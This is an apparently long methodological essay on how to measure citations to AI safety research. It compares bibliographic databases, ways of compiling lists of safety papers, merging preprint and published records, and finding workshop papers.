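The two estimates can't be fully reconciled without knowing the year of the snapshot and how Miura matched papers in November. The explanation matters for AI safety because if OpenAlex merged the missing preprints into published records, their citations are probably still in the database, but if it lost them, their references may be gone too. Papers that exist only as preprints can help show which happened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dates from 2016, within the affected years, and has no journal DOI under which OpenAlex could have filed it. A researcher could identify the real gaps by looking up a few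 hundred such papers by arXiv DOI, searching by title for those not found, and then repeating the search with the expansion included.

Even a 97% match rate would show only that the records exist, not that they include reference lists.

Miura and Sakata note that major databases generally don't index preprints without DOIs. They excluded PhilArchive, a repository for philosophy papers, because it didn't assign DOIs. Databases that cover the technical literature well may therefore miss philosophical work on AI safety that appears only on PhilArchive.

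### Comparisons with Scopus and Web of Science

OpenAlex has far more records than its commercial rivals. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, compared its 464 million works after the Walden system rewrite with about 90 million in Scopus. Much of the difference is datasets and other items that nobody would include in a ranking of papers, so readers can learn little about citations from the totals.

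A better test is to compare the references that different databases record for the same papers. Borrego and Urbano summarise a 2025 study in which Culbert and colleagues did this for 16.8 million recent publications shared by OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, compared with 727 million in Scopus and 725 million in Web of Science, or about 35 per paper in OpenAlex and 43 in each of the others.

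Scopus and Web of Science keep references to works outside their collections, while OpenAlex discards them. This difference matters less than it appears to, because a standard citation count includes only references to works the database has indexed, and Culbert and colleagues found that all three databases had similar numbers of these. However, they compared only papers found in all three databases, which excludes research available only on arXiv. The result supports using OpenAlex for published papers but does not show how well it handles the rest of the AI safety literature.

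Databases can also agree well overall but poorly for particular groups. Scheidsteger and colleagues (2025) compared field-adjusted citation scores in OpenAlex, Scopus, Web of Science and Dimensions for about 335,000 articles published between 2013 and 2017 by 48 German universities. The scores generally agreed for individual articles but differed significantly when grouped by university and subject. A ranking of AI safety organisations would rest on far fewer papers, so it should be at least as sensitive to the choice of database.

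Both studies almost certainly used data from before Walden, so their figures for OpenAlex may understate how many references it has now.

### False citations

*Publications with many more citations in OpenAlex than in other databases* (2025) describes an extreme case of overcounting that Gabor Schubert found while checking publications from Stockholm University. A 2019 psychology article in *Scientific Reports* had 1,787 citations in OpenAlex but only 30 to 40 in Scopus, Web of Science, Dimensions and Crossref. Most of the citing papers were about unrelated subjects, and those that Schubert opened didn't cite the article. OpenAlex had evidently matched other papers' references to the wrong work.

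This happened before Walden, and Schubert found only a few such articles. But even one could distort a ranking of AI safety papers, because 1,700 false citations could put a minor paper near the top.

People can also create false citations on purpose. A 2024 study by Besançon and colleagues found such citations in Crossref and called them "sneaked" references. Borrego and Urbano point out that Crossref doesn't clean the metadata it receives, which leaves OpenAlex more exposed than Semantic Scholar, which builds its citation links from the bibliography in the PDF. The 2024 study covered only three journals from one publisher, so its figure of 9% is weak evidence about publishing as a whole.

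Google Scholar is vulnerable in a different way, because anyone can follow its instructions for individual authors with a made-up paper. A person who wanted a higher citation count could upload several such papers to a personal website, each citing many of their own publications, and no human would review the references before Google Scholar counted them. These citations would be hard to spot in the total but easier to see in the list of citing documents, because they would cluster on one obscure site and be missing from other databases.

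A high count is not suspicious by itself. A good first check is to compare the OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar counts, since the two databases obtain references differently and are less likely to share an error. If one count is several times higher, the researcher can do as Schubert did and look at the citing papers' subjects, then search a sample of their bibliographies for the work.

### Whether the wider coverage is worth the errors

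Peer-reviewed papers also cite preprints that never reach a journal. Miura and Sakata studied biology articles in long-established journals with in-house editors and found that, at the peak in 2021, nearly 19% cited at least one preprint that had not appeared in a journal after at least two years. Such citations were still much rarer than the number of preprints would predict. The share of articles with such citations is probably higher in machine learning, where researchers rely much more on arXiv. Someone who distrusts unreviewed papers might still prefer Scopus or Web of Science, but a database without proper records for preprints can't count these citations.

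The errors are also easier to repair in the wider databases. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar let a researcher download the individual citing papers behind a count. The researcher can then remove a false citation, or discard every citation from a preprint and keep only those from journals and conferences. Nobody can add citations from preprints to Scopus's standard counts.

OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar is a better starting point than Google Scholar for counting AI safety research, with the most cited works then checked by hand. Google Scholar helps with that check because it may find citing documents that the other two lack, but those extra citations also need checking.

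## Compiling the list of safety works to be counted

Three recent studies differ on which organisations lead AI safety research. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus and found the universities of Louisville and Oxford tied for first with 25 papers each. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, used a much larger collection that it had built itself for *Still a drop in the bucket*, and found Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in the lead. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six American universities and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

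The third study ranks by citations and the other two by number of papers, but this only partly explains why their rankings differ. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the 20 most productive institutions in the Scopus study, probably because much of what they publish doesn't have a full record in Scopus. Works missing from a study's list don't count toward its ranking, however often people cite them.

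Compiling a list takes five steps:

1. Define AI safety, including the borderline cases.
2. Choose the databases, websites, years and organisations to cover.
3. Search them.
4. Screen the results against the definition.
5. Add known works that the search missed.

### Defining safety and choosing sources

No journal or subject category defines the field of AI safety, so each study has to define it. ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects, which includes robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, define the field much more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. They put papers on the robustness of small image classifiers in a separate class for reliability.

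Small exclusions can matter as much as the main definition. ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas, a category that includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This rule is reasonable for measuring how much research gets done but poor for ranking papers by citations, because later papers often cite agendas. Testing a draft definition on a few dozen familiar works before searching is a good precaution. ETO's analysts did something similar, labelling articles by hand and revising the definition over several rounds.

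Choosing sources includes choosing dates and organisations. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, covered only research by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024. Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in December 2021, weeks too early to be included.

### Searching

Azmi and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus for "AI safety" and "safe AI" and retrieved 608 records. This kind of search misses the many papers in the field that don't use its name. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano and colleagues, has neither phrase in its abstract, though Scopus covers the proceedings it appeared in. The most cited paper in the results is a 2021 proposal for independent audits, with 104 citations. Christiano's paper almost certainly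 has far more in Scopus, so it is missing from the results because of the search terms, not the database's coverage.

A broader query can still miss relevant papers. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined a term such as "machine learning", a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about building or running a system. The abstract by Christiano and colleagues has no word with any of those three beginnings. Their paper appears in the review anyway, probably because the reviewers also followed references.

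Testing a query on known safety papers shows what it misses. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, wrote 114 safety keywords and tested them on 75 known safety papers and 75 unrelated ones. The keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 41% of the unrelated ones.

Neither the 91% nor the 41% is a reliable estimate for the real search. The known papers came from the same surveys as the keywords, which inflates the 91%. The 41% can't be typical of the whole collection, where only about 12% of papers matched any keyword, even with a second list of 102 ethics terms. A test set from an independent source, such as a course reading list, would give a less biased estimate of recall.

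### Screening

Screening was light in the Scopus study, so its 20 most cited papers include a review of methods for estimating the state of aircraft batteries. Azmi and colleagues describe their final dataset as peer-reviewed, original work, yet it contains 15 "conference reviews", eight notes, three editorials and an erratum.

Language models now do much of this work, because they can read tens of thousands of abstracts. Silva and Oduro used them to screen 69,290 papers in two passes. The first pass kept 3,172 possible safety papers, including uncertain cases, because a later pass could remove these but couldn't recover papers already dropped. The second pass, which used a longer prompt with worked examples of borderline cases, confirmed 2,182.

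A model from another family agreed with 85% of the original model's decisions to confirm or reject a paper. Because most papers passed, the two models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. A human reviewer then looked at 34 disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. The labels are probably reliable enough for trends across thousands of papers, but for a ranking of the top 50, someone should read the abstracts.

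### Adding what the search missed

Reviewers often fill gaps by snowballing, which means starting from a few important papers and checking the works they cite and the later works that cite them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from 11 papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and added 117 candidates to the 2,666 from their database search. After screening, 383 remained. Their findings cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which has no full record in either database, so it must have come from outside the search.

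Organisations' own websites are another place to look for papers. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers when they searched OpenAlex by institution, though the database may have included some without an affiliation. After adding papers from Anthropic's website and dividing credit among co-authors' institutions, they credited the company with 62 generative AI papers and 8,127 citations, placing it among the leading organisations in their results.

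Their list still lacks OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which they report has about 13,000 citations. The list contains only an earlier item with a different title and no citation count. OpenAI's total for all generative AI research in the study is 17,709 citations, so this one paper would have raised that total by almost three quarters. Before publishing a ranking, it is worth asking a few people in the field which ten works they expect at the top and checking that the list includes them all.

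Additions need a rule, because someone who adds whatever comes to mind will favour famous authors and organisations. Delaney and colleagues used the same two searches for all three companies, and considered only papers that were linked from the company's website or were on arXiv with a safety term in the title and a first author at the company. This misses some relevant work, but the omissions don't depend on how well the researchers know each company. Software can also introduce errors. Faults in the code wrongly excluded some papers from the first version of their report, and they issued a correction in September 2024. A record of how each work entered the list makes such faults easier to find.

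### Seven lists compared

| List | Sources and years | Search and screening | Size | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Scopus and Web of Science to November 2023, plus snowballing | Keywords, then reading | 383 | Safety research covers much more than existential risk |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus, 1995 to June 2025 | Two phrases, light cleaning | 608 | 82% of the papers date from 2021 or later; the US and UK lead |
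| ETO | Merged Academic Corpus, 2018–2023 | Classifier built from hand-labelled articles | About 45,000 | Safety is growing fast but is about 2% of AI research |
| Strauss and colleagues | OpenAlex and company websites, 2020 to March 2025 | Institutions and keywords, then a language model | 1,178 | Companies neglect the risks of AI systems already in use |
| Delaney and colleagues | Three companies' websites and arXiv, 2022 to July 2024 | Links and title keywords, then reading | 80 | 50 papers concern human feedback or interpretability |
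| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | 6,442, including ethics | Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Two passes by language models | 2,182 | Safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers and almost never addresses racial harm |

Even a published total can be ambiguous. Strauss and colleagues report 1,178 safety papers among 9,439 on generative AI, but their breakdown gives 8,261 for "all" generative AI papers. Since 1,178 and 8,261 add up to 9,439, either the row labelled "all" excludes the safety papers or the total includes them twice. Safety papers make up 12% of generative AI papers in the first case and 14% in the second.

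The five example works from earlier would fare badly on these lists:

| List | Example works it could contain | Why the others are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*; possibly *Ignore Previous Prompt* | Cotra's report is a forecast and doesn't meet the criteria |
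| Azmi and colleagues | None | No full record in Scopus, or no matching phrase |
| ETO | *Ignore Previous Prompt*; the transformer circuits article if the corpus has a record of it | Two are too early, and Cotra's report falls outside the definition |
| Strauss and colleagues | The transformer circuits article | Too early, or from an organisation not covered |
| Delaney and colleagues | None | Too early, or from an organisation not covered |
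| Roytburg and Miller | None | Too early, or not in the proceedings |
| Silva and Oduro | None | Too early, or not in the main conference programme |

No list could contain Cotra's report. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the paper by Christiano and colleagues are too old for five of the seven lists, whichever database is used. Most of these studies aim to describe recent research, so their date limits make sense. But a reader who treats one of them as a list of the field's most important work will miss papers that much of the other work builds on.

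### Separating the database from the definition

To measure the effect of the definition, one needs two studies that classified the same papers. Silva and Oduro provide such a comparison by matching 4,317 papers with the list by Roytburg and Miller, who count robustness and related work as safety and had labelled 1,882 of the matched papers that way. Silva and Oduro's classification of those 1,882 papers was:

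| Silva and Oduro's class | Share |
|---|---|
| Safety | 27% |
| Reliability | 31% |
| General machine learning | 32% |
| Ethics | 10% |

Nearly three quarters of the safety papers drop out when the boundary moves. The database can't explain this, because both studies sorted the same papers. They used different language models, which may explain some of the drop. But the two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics, so careless sorting is unlikely to be the main cause.

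Moving the boundary can also change the top of a citation ranking. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use citation counts to pick influential papers for each type of risk. For adversarial attacks, they include a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues on images altered to fool a classifier. That paper is one of the most cited in machine learning and would outrank almost anything on alignment. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, it would count as reliability research and be left out of the ranking.

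The choice of database also affects the list, even when the definition of safety stays fixed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would meet almost any definition, but Scopus has no full record of it, so rewording the query can't retrieve it.

Search terms are a third cause, and people easily mistake them for the other two. The two phrases used by Azmi and colleagues matched 290 of the papers on their list by the end of 2023. The broader query by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh returned 2,666 by November of that year, about nine times as many. Some of the extra papers came from Web of Science, and most of them failed the later screening, so the true gap is smaller.

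Most pairs of lists differ in several ways. ETO's list has about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, while Silva and Oduro's has 320 from 2020 to 2023. ETO's broader definition accounts for part of the difference. But the ten conferences Silva and Oduro drew from published only 34,617 papers on all subjects in those four years, so their list would be shorter than ETO's even if every one of those papers were about safety.

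Anyone compiling a new list can separate the effect of the database from the effect of the definition by changing one at a time, first using the same definition in two databases and then two definitions in the same database. The second comparison is easy if each paper on a borderline topic (robustness, bias or explainability) is labeled, because one filter can then remove the whole group without a new search.

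### Should the list include only peer-reviewed work?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh rely mainly on peer-reviewed papers because review sets a minimum standard of quality and because others can repeat a documented search of an established index. Roytburg and Miller add three reasons for leaving out arXiv. Unreviewed preprints may not reflect who takes part in a research community. Many of them later appear at conferences, so a study could count the same work twice. ArXiv is also too large to search completely, and following links between authors instead would distort a study of who works with whom.

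Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. Double counting is a risk, but merging the versions of a work prevents it without discarding the work. The worry about following links between authors applies to studies of collaboration, but a citation study can search arXiv by subject and keyword.

Anyone can rerun a search on a dated copy of OpenAlex, so repeatability doesn't depend on peer review. A search may not be repeatable even when its query is documented. The query by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accepts almost any machine learning paper whose abstract contains the words "robust" and "model". It should match far more than 2,666 papers in two large databases, so they probably applied a further limit.

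The most serious argument for a quality threshold is that a list without one fills up with papers that nobody checked. How much this matters depends on the statistic. A thousand uncited preprints wouldn't change the 20 most cited works, but they would lower the average citation count and could raise an organisation's paper count.

The threshold removes much of what a study of AI safety is meant to measure. Four of the five example works never appeared in a journal or a main conference programme. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may have overlooked important preprints and that they left out discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and they call for later reviews to include such material.

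Their partial remedy, snowballing from influential papers, creates its own bias. Unreviewed papers need a link to a well-known work to enter their list, while peer-reviewed papers can enter however obscure they are. This would make unreviewed research look more influential in a citation ranking than it is on average.

The restriction also affects what a study can conclude. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that safety research is much broader than concern about existential risk. Their 383 papers show that the broader work exists, but they don't reliably show its share of the field. The search favoured papers on robustness and left out the forums where people discuss existential risk most, so it is unsurprising that the largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers.

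Research on tests for dangerous capabilities presents a similar problem. Silva and Oduro find that only 11 of 2,182 conference papers (0.5%) are mainly about such tests, compared with 9 of the 80 company papers (11%) that Delaney and colleagues collected from websites and arXiv. The two studies define their categories differently, and companies have their own reasons to run these tests. Still, someone who looked only at conferences could easily conclude that hardly anyone works on the subject.

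A list limited to peer-reviewed works is right for a question about peer-reviewed literature, such as how safety's share of conference papers has changed. For a question about which safety work mattered most, a better list includes everything that meets the definition and records whether each work passed peer review. The compiler can then publish the ranking with and without the unreviewed works, and readers who distrust preprints can use the second version.

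## Merging the preprint and published versions of a paper

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the transformer paper had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and only 6,466 in OpenAlex. They say this is because Google Scholar combines the citations to every version of a paper, while OpenAlex keeps the preprint and published versions as separate records and divides the citations among them.

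OpenAlex's documentation describes one record for each work, with a list of the "locations" where readers can find its versions. Versions of the same work do end up in separate records when matching fails, but this probably explains only part of such a large gap.

### Where the missing citations went

Merging records can recover only the citations that OpenAlex attached to a different record. Citations are still lost when papers are missing, reference lists are empty or matching fails.

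*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that in October 2023, Semantic Scholar's citation counts averaged 1.9 times OpenAlex's for papers with the same DOI in both, and 4.2 times for OpenAI's papers. If Google Scholar's counts exceeded OpenAlex's by similar factors, OpenAlex would have between about 50,000 and 110,000 citations for *Attention Is All You Need*. This estimate is crude, since Google Scholar probably finds more citations than Semantic Scholar, and OpenAlex has rebuilt its database since 2023. But Google Scholar's reported count for the paper is 32 times OpenAlex's, so tens of thousands of citations are probably recorded elsewhere in OpenAlex or were never matched.

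One record may hold many citations that belong to another paper. *openalex scraper*, a collection of OpenAlex records hosted on Hugging Face in August 2026, lists 77,290 citations for a 2023 paper, "Exploiting Generative AI to Scale up Intelligent Tutoring Systems". A recent paper on tutoring software can't plausibly have that many, so they must belong to something else. *Attention Is All You Need* is a good candidate, because OpenAlex files the record under natural language processing, where few papers have so many citations. The collection doesn't list the citing papers, but anyone can test this idea by reading the bibliographies of a few dozen of them.

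If the citations do belong to *Attention Is All You Need*, its two records have at most 83,756 citations in total, and the split explains up to 39% of the gap. The other 123,000 or so would be missing from OpenAlex, unmatched, or attached to other records. Some could also be duplicates or errors in Google Scholar.

The smaller record also had the wrong DOI and date. Srivatsa (2025), in *Older works referencing newer works*, asked on OpenAlex's message board why a 2020 paper seemed to cite *Attention Is All You Need* as a 2025 paper. Another user, Samuel Mok, traced the date to LangTaoSha, a Chinese preprint server that had registered eight DOIs for copies of the paper, all leading to dead pages. OpenAlex had given its record one of those DOIs and its date. Schubert then looked up the 2020 paper and found that it correctly cited the 2017 conference version, so OpenAlex had matched the citation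 to the right work.

Schubert also noted that the conference version has no DOI, which made a false one possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano and colleagues, appeared in the same proceedings and could presumably have the same error.

### How each database joins versions

| Database | Preprint and published version | What the usual citation count covers |
|---|---|---|
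| Google Scholar | One entry for the whole group | All versions in the group |
| Semantic Scholar | One record | All versions it has merged |
| OpenAlex | One record, if the matching works | Citations attached to that record |
| Scopus | Two records without a link | The published version only |
| Web of Science | Linked records in separate databases | The version in the record, not both |

Google Scholar's groups can be very large. Schubert counted about 70 versions of *Attention Is All You Need*, on various websites and repositories.

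When a paper appears on arXiv and then at the conference ICLR, Semantic Scholar merges the two versions into one record and pools their citations, according to *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Elazar and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar by title and found records for 99% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 81% of those it had rejected. These rates show that Semantic Scholar covers the conference well, but they don't measure how often it merges versions correctly.

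Merging also affects dates. Semantic Scholar uses the day a paper first became available from any of its sources, whereas OpenAlex uses the year of the version it treats as the main one. A preprint from December 2021 that appeared at a conference in 2022 could therefore have a different year in each database.

According to its help pages, OpenAlex matches repository records to its existing works by DOI or title. Summers (2024), in *Record location linking*, gives an example of a successful match, in which a single record covers both an article in *Contemporary Mathematics* and its arXiv preprint. A merged record's DOI field normally holds only the published version's DOI, so a lookup by arXiv DOI can miss the work.

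### Split records and wrong joins

Small differences in a title can be enough to split a work into separate records. In the forum thread *Works that share DOI?*, a user checked some OpenAlex duplicates and found that nearly all had titles with umlauts or mathematical symbols, which sources had written differently. Borrego and Urbano found that even a *Nature* article had two OpenAlex records, one from the journal and the other from PubMed, an index of medical literature.

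Some papers in *openalex scraper* are split into two records, each with more than 15,000 citations. *Batch Normalization*, a 2015 paper on training neural networks, has one record with 24,402 citations and another with 15,695. The second has a different DOI, is dated 2024 and lists only one of the two authors, but it links to the same arXiv preprint. *Array Programming with NumPy* has records with 22,937 and 18,810 citations. The smaller one has no DOI and abbreviates the authors' first names.

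The opposite error, in which one record combines two different works, is harder to notice. The same collection has a record that links to the arXiv preprint of *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, a 2017 paper whose method OpenAI later used to train language models on human feedback. But the record is titled "Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions", and its authors and DOI also come from other papers. A search for the 2017 paper by title will miss this record and its 11,355 citations, and someone who looks up the anomaly paper by DOI may conclude that it is one of the most influential papers in its field.

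At least six heavily cited records in the collection have this kind of mismatch, including the one about tutoring systems. All six have DOIs from Schloss Dagstuhl, which suggests that OpenAlex mishandled that publisher's data. The fault could also have occurred when the records were copied, so the live records are worth checking.

Schubert suggested detecting such errors automatically by flagging any work that many older papers cite. This would catch the *Attention Is All You Need* record with the 2025 date but miss the *Proximal Policy Optimization* record, which still has the correct date of July 2017.

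### A merging procedure

OpenAIRE, a European research database, treats two records as the same if they have the same identifier, or if they have the same title and authors and are compatible types of document. A slightly more flexible version of this rule works for a list of AI safety papers:

1. Put the identifiers into a standard form. Remove the suffix that marks an arXiv revision, such as "v2", and extract arXiv numbers from links and from arXiv's own DOIs.
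2. Join records that share an arXiv number or a DOI, unless their titles clearly disagree.
3. Normalise the remaining titles by making them lower case and removing accents, punctuation and mathematical formatting. Propose a match where the titles are nearly identical, most of the authors' surnames agree and the years are close.
4. Check doubtful pairs by hand, including any with matching identifiers but different titles.
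5. Give all records of a work a shared number, and keep the original records with a note of the rule that joined them.

The arXiv number is the best identifier to start with because it stays the same when a paper is revised. Vaswani and colleagues' paper has the same number across all seven arXiv versions, the last from August 2023. The number would also join the two *Batch Normalization* records, whose years and author lists differ. The *NumPy* records need the third step because one of them has no DOI.

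A DOI is less useful for matching a preprint to its published version, since the two may have different DOIs. *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?* (2025), which describes France's system for tracking open research, recommends checking DataCite's field for related identifiers. Occasionally a single version has two DOIs. Crossref's *double trouble with dois* reports that 0.8% of 524,496 DOIs had a duplicate that the registry hadn't marked as one.

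A large gap between the publication years of two records is a reason to doubt that they are the same paper, but it should never rule out a match, because OpenAlex has dated a 2015 paper to 2024 and a 2017 paper to 2025. Comparing years is most useful for generic titles, since two papers a decade apart could easily be different works by the same person.

Matching software usually gives each pair a score, so someone has to choose the threshold for accepting a match. EPPI-Centre's *Matching records to OpenAlex* describes systematic review software that accepts matches scoring above 0.8 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.8 to the user. Those numbers only make sense for that program's scoring, but any program can set a middle range for human review.

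Someone checking whether two records belong to the same paper can compare the abstracts, the author lists and the comments on the arXiv page. Papers that grew between versions are harder to judge. A four-page workshop paper may become a ten-page conference paper with new experiments, and researchers sometimes publish a conference paper and a longer journal article under the same title. For a ranking of influence, merging the versions makes sense if the main result is the same, because later authors often cite whichever version they find first. The compiler should decide whether to merge them before looking at the citation counts.

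A sample of the accepted matches also needs checking. *work duplicates overview*, from an individual's project to clean up OpenAlex data, reports a test of up to 50 pairs for each matching rule. The test at first counted pairs with different titles as errors, but many of these pairs were the same article listed under its English and Spanish titles, so the matching was more accurate than the first results indicated.

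### How well automatic matching works

*PreprintResolver* (Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich, 2023) describes a tool that takes an arXiv number and looks for a published version in dblp, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If a database already links a candidate to the preprint, the tool mainly checks that the candidate has a venue and that the DOIs don't conflict. It doesn't compare their titles, because authors often change them before publication. Without such a link, the titles must differ by less than 5% of their characters, and more than 70% of the authors must match.

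These limits are strict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* has a 50-character title, so the tool would allow only two changed letters. If a two-author preprint gained a third author before publication, only 67% of the authors would match and the tool would reject the pair.

Bloch and colleagues tested the tool on 1,000 computer science preprints from before 2022 whose arXiv records gave no DOI or journal reference for a published version. It found one for 603 of them:

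| Database | Share of preprints with a published version found |
|---|---|
| dblp | 51.1% |
| Semantic Scholar | 48.7% |
| Crossref | 46.8% |
| OpenAlex | 29.9% |
| All four combined | 60.3% |

The 60.3% isn't the tool's recall, because some of the other 397 preprints were never published, and the test didn't establish how many. All four databases found a published version for only 186 of the preprints, which shows the value of using several. OpenAlex's low figure may be out of date, since it is from 2023, when the tool couldn't look up arXiv numbers there directly.

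The matches were mostly right. Bloch and colleagues checked 100 of the 603 by hand, and the tool had found at least one plausible published version for each. For nine preprints it gave two candidates, and in three of those cases at least one candidate was wrong or impossible to trace. They recommend the tool for individual searches that a person reviews, but not for bulk use. A ranking falls between these two uses, because a researcher can run the tool on the whole list and review the works near the top.

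Author-supplied links are not enough to match preprints with their published versions. As of January 2023, 78% of computer science preprints on arXiv had neither a DOI nor a journal reference for a published version. The free-text comments were more helpful and included the venue for 46 of the 100 preprints in the manual check.

Other methods have done better in medicine than in computer science. According to Bloch and colleagues, a tool for matching medical COVID-19 preprints to published articles was right 91.5% of the time and found 90.9% of the true matches. An earlier study linked 64% of all arXiv preprints to Web of Science but fewer than 20% of those in computer science, perhaps because much of the field's work appears at conferences. The medical results are therefore a poor guide to how well these methods would match AI safety papers.

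### Counting citations to the merged work

The totals alone aren't enough to combine two records. A researcher also needs the lists of citing records, because some may be on both. Let A be the set of records that cite the preprint and B the set that cite the published version. With |A| and |B| for the sizes of these sets and |A∩B| for the number of records in both, the combined count is:

|A| + |B| − |A∩B|

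A citing record can be in both sets if its bibliography lists both versions, or if the database matched one reference to two records.

Take an invented safety paper with 180 citations to its preprint record and 90 to its conference record. Fifteen citing records appear in both sets, and 35 of the remaining citing records are second versions of others, such as the conference version of a preprint that also cites the paper. The count then depends on the rule:

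| Rule | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Largest record only | 180 | 180 |
| Sum | 180 + 90 | 270 |
| Overlap removed | 180 + 90 − 15 | 255 |
| Citing versions merged too | 255 − 35 | 220 |

The formula can't account for the 35 records that are second versions of a citing paper. If a citing paper's preprint cites A and its conference version cites B, the two sets share no record of that paper, even though both citations come from the same research. The simplest solution is to combine the lists, merge the citing records by the same procedure, and count the distinct works that remain. This also works for a cited paper with three or more records.

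For a ranking of which safety research mattered, 220 is the best count because it shows how many separate pieces of research cite the paper. The extra work is manageable because automatic matching, with a small sample checked by hand, is usually enough for the citing papers. A wrong merge of two citing papers changes a count by one, while a wrong merge involving a ranked paper can change it by thousands.

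The count of 255 is better for comparison with the count shown in another database, if that database also counts each version of a citing paper separately. Someone studying whether people cite preprints or published versions needs the separate counts of 180 and 90.

When only totals are available, the largest record and the sum of the records give lower and upper bounds on the combined citation count, before any merging of the citing papers' versions. For *Batch Normalization*, these bounds are 24,402 and 40,097, so using only the largest record could omit up to 39% of the citations. This undercounting most affects papers whose citations are evenly split between records, and could lower their rank for no good reason.

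*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, applies a similar rule across databases. For each of its 120,323 papers, it uses the larger of the OpenAlex and Crossref counts as a lower bound on the true number. This bound is valid only if the larger count contains no false or duplicate citations. For the tutoring paper, the rule would give 77,290.

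## Finding workshop papers and correcting missing venues

Databases often omit a paper's venue or list the wrong one, so a researcher who has merged a paper's versions may still not know where it appeared. This affects anyone who counts papers by conference or limits a ranking to leading venues. Many of these errors involve workshop papers. A workshop is a small meeting, usually one day long, that runs alongside a conference such as NeurIPS but has its own organisers and reviewers. Perez and Ribeiro presented *Ignore Previous Prompt* at a workshop.

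### Where to find workshop papers

*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) calls all NeurIPS workshop papers "non-archival", meaning that they stay out of the proceedings, and lets each workshop's organisers decide whether to make accepted papers public. ICLR, by contrast, required its 2026 workshops to post accepted papers by 1 March on OpenReview, a website that conferences use to manage submissions and reviews.

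Some workshop organisers arrange formal publication of their papers. *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR), which publishes the ICML proceedings, also has volumes from workshops at ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2024. Other workshop papers are only on the workshop's website or arXiv.

| Where the paper is | How a database can find it | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenReview | Crawling, since there is usually no DOI | Missing, or credited to the main conference |
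| PMLR volume | Crawling the volume's pages | Late, or mixed up with conference papers in the same series |
| Workshop website | Crawling, if the site stays online | Missing |
| arXiv only | arXiv's own records and DOIs | Listed as a preprint with no workshop |

Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar crawl the web, so they are more likely than OpenAlex to find a paper that is only on OpenReview or a workshop's website. They can still be slow to index papers. According to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google often indexes only part of a large volume in the first months, and PMLR can't ask it to add individual papers.

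A database that takes its record of a paper from arXiv may not show that the paper appeared at a workshop. If the workshop's name appears only in the free-text comments, as with *Ignore Previous Prompt*, software that reads just the structured fields will list the paper as a preprint.

A database can make the opposite error, crediting a workshop paper to the main conference, when it shortens "ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022" to "NeurIPS" or stores the name of a series without the volume. For example, dblp lists volume 202 of *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR)* as ICML 2023 and volume 203 as a workshop on transfer learning from December 2022. Without the volume number, papers from the two appear to share a venue.

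Journal papers presented at conferences can cause similar confusion. NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 papers from three journals for presentation at that year's conference, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. An author may correctly list such a paper as "presented at NeurIPS", but its venue is still the journal.

### How accurate are Semantic Scholar's conference lists?

In *MasterSet*, Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected papers from the official websites of 15 venues to build a test for software that recommends citations. For four of the conferences, they queried Semantic Scholar's API for each year's papers, compared the results with the official lists, and found errors in every year they tested.

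| Conference | Years | Wrongly included | Missing | Missing as a share of official papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 2010–2025 | 7,861 | 6,715 | 38% |
| NeurIPS | 2000–2024 | 2,622 | 2,105 | 9% |
| ICLR | 2013–2025 | 6,677 | 6,343 | More than 38% |
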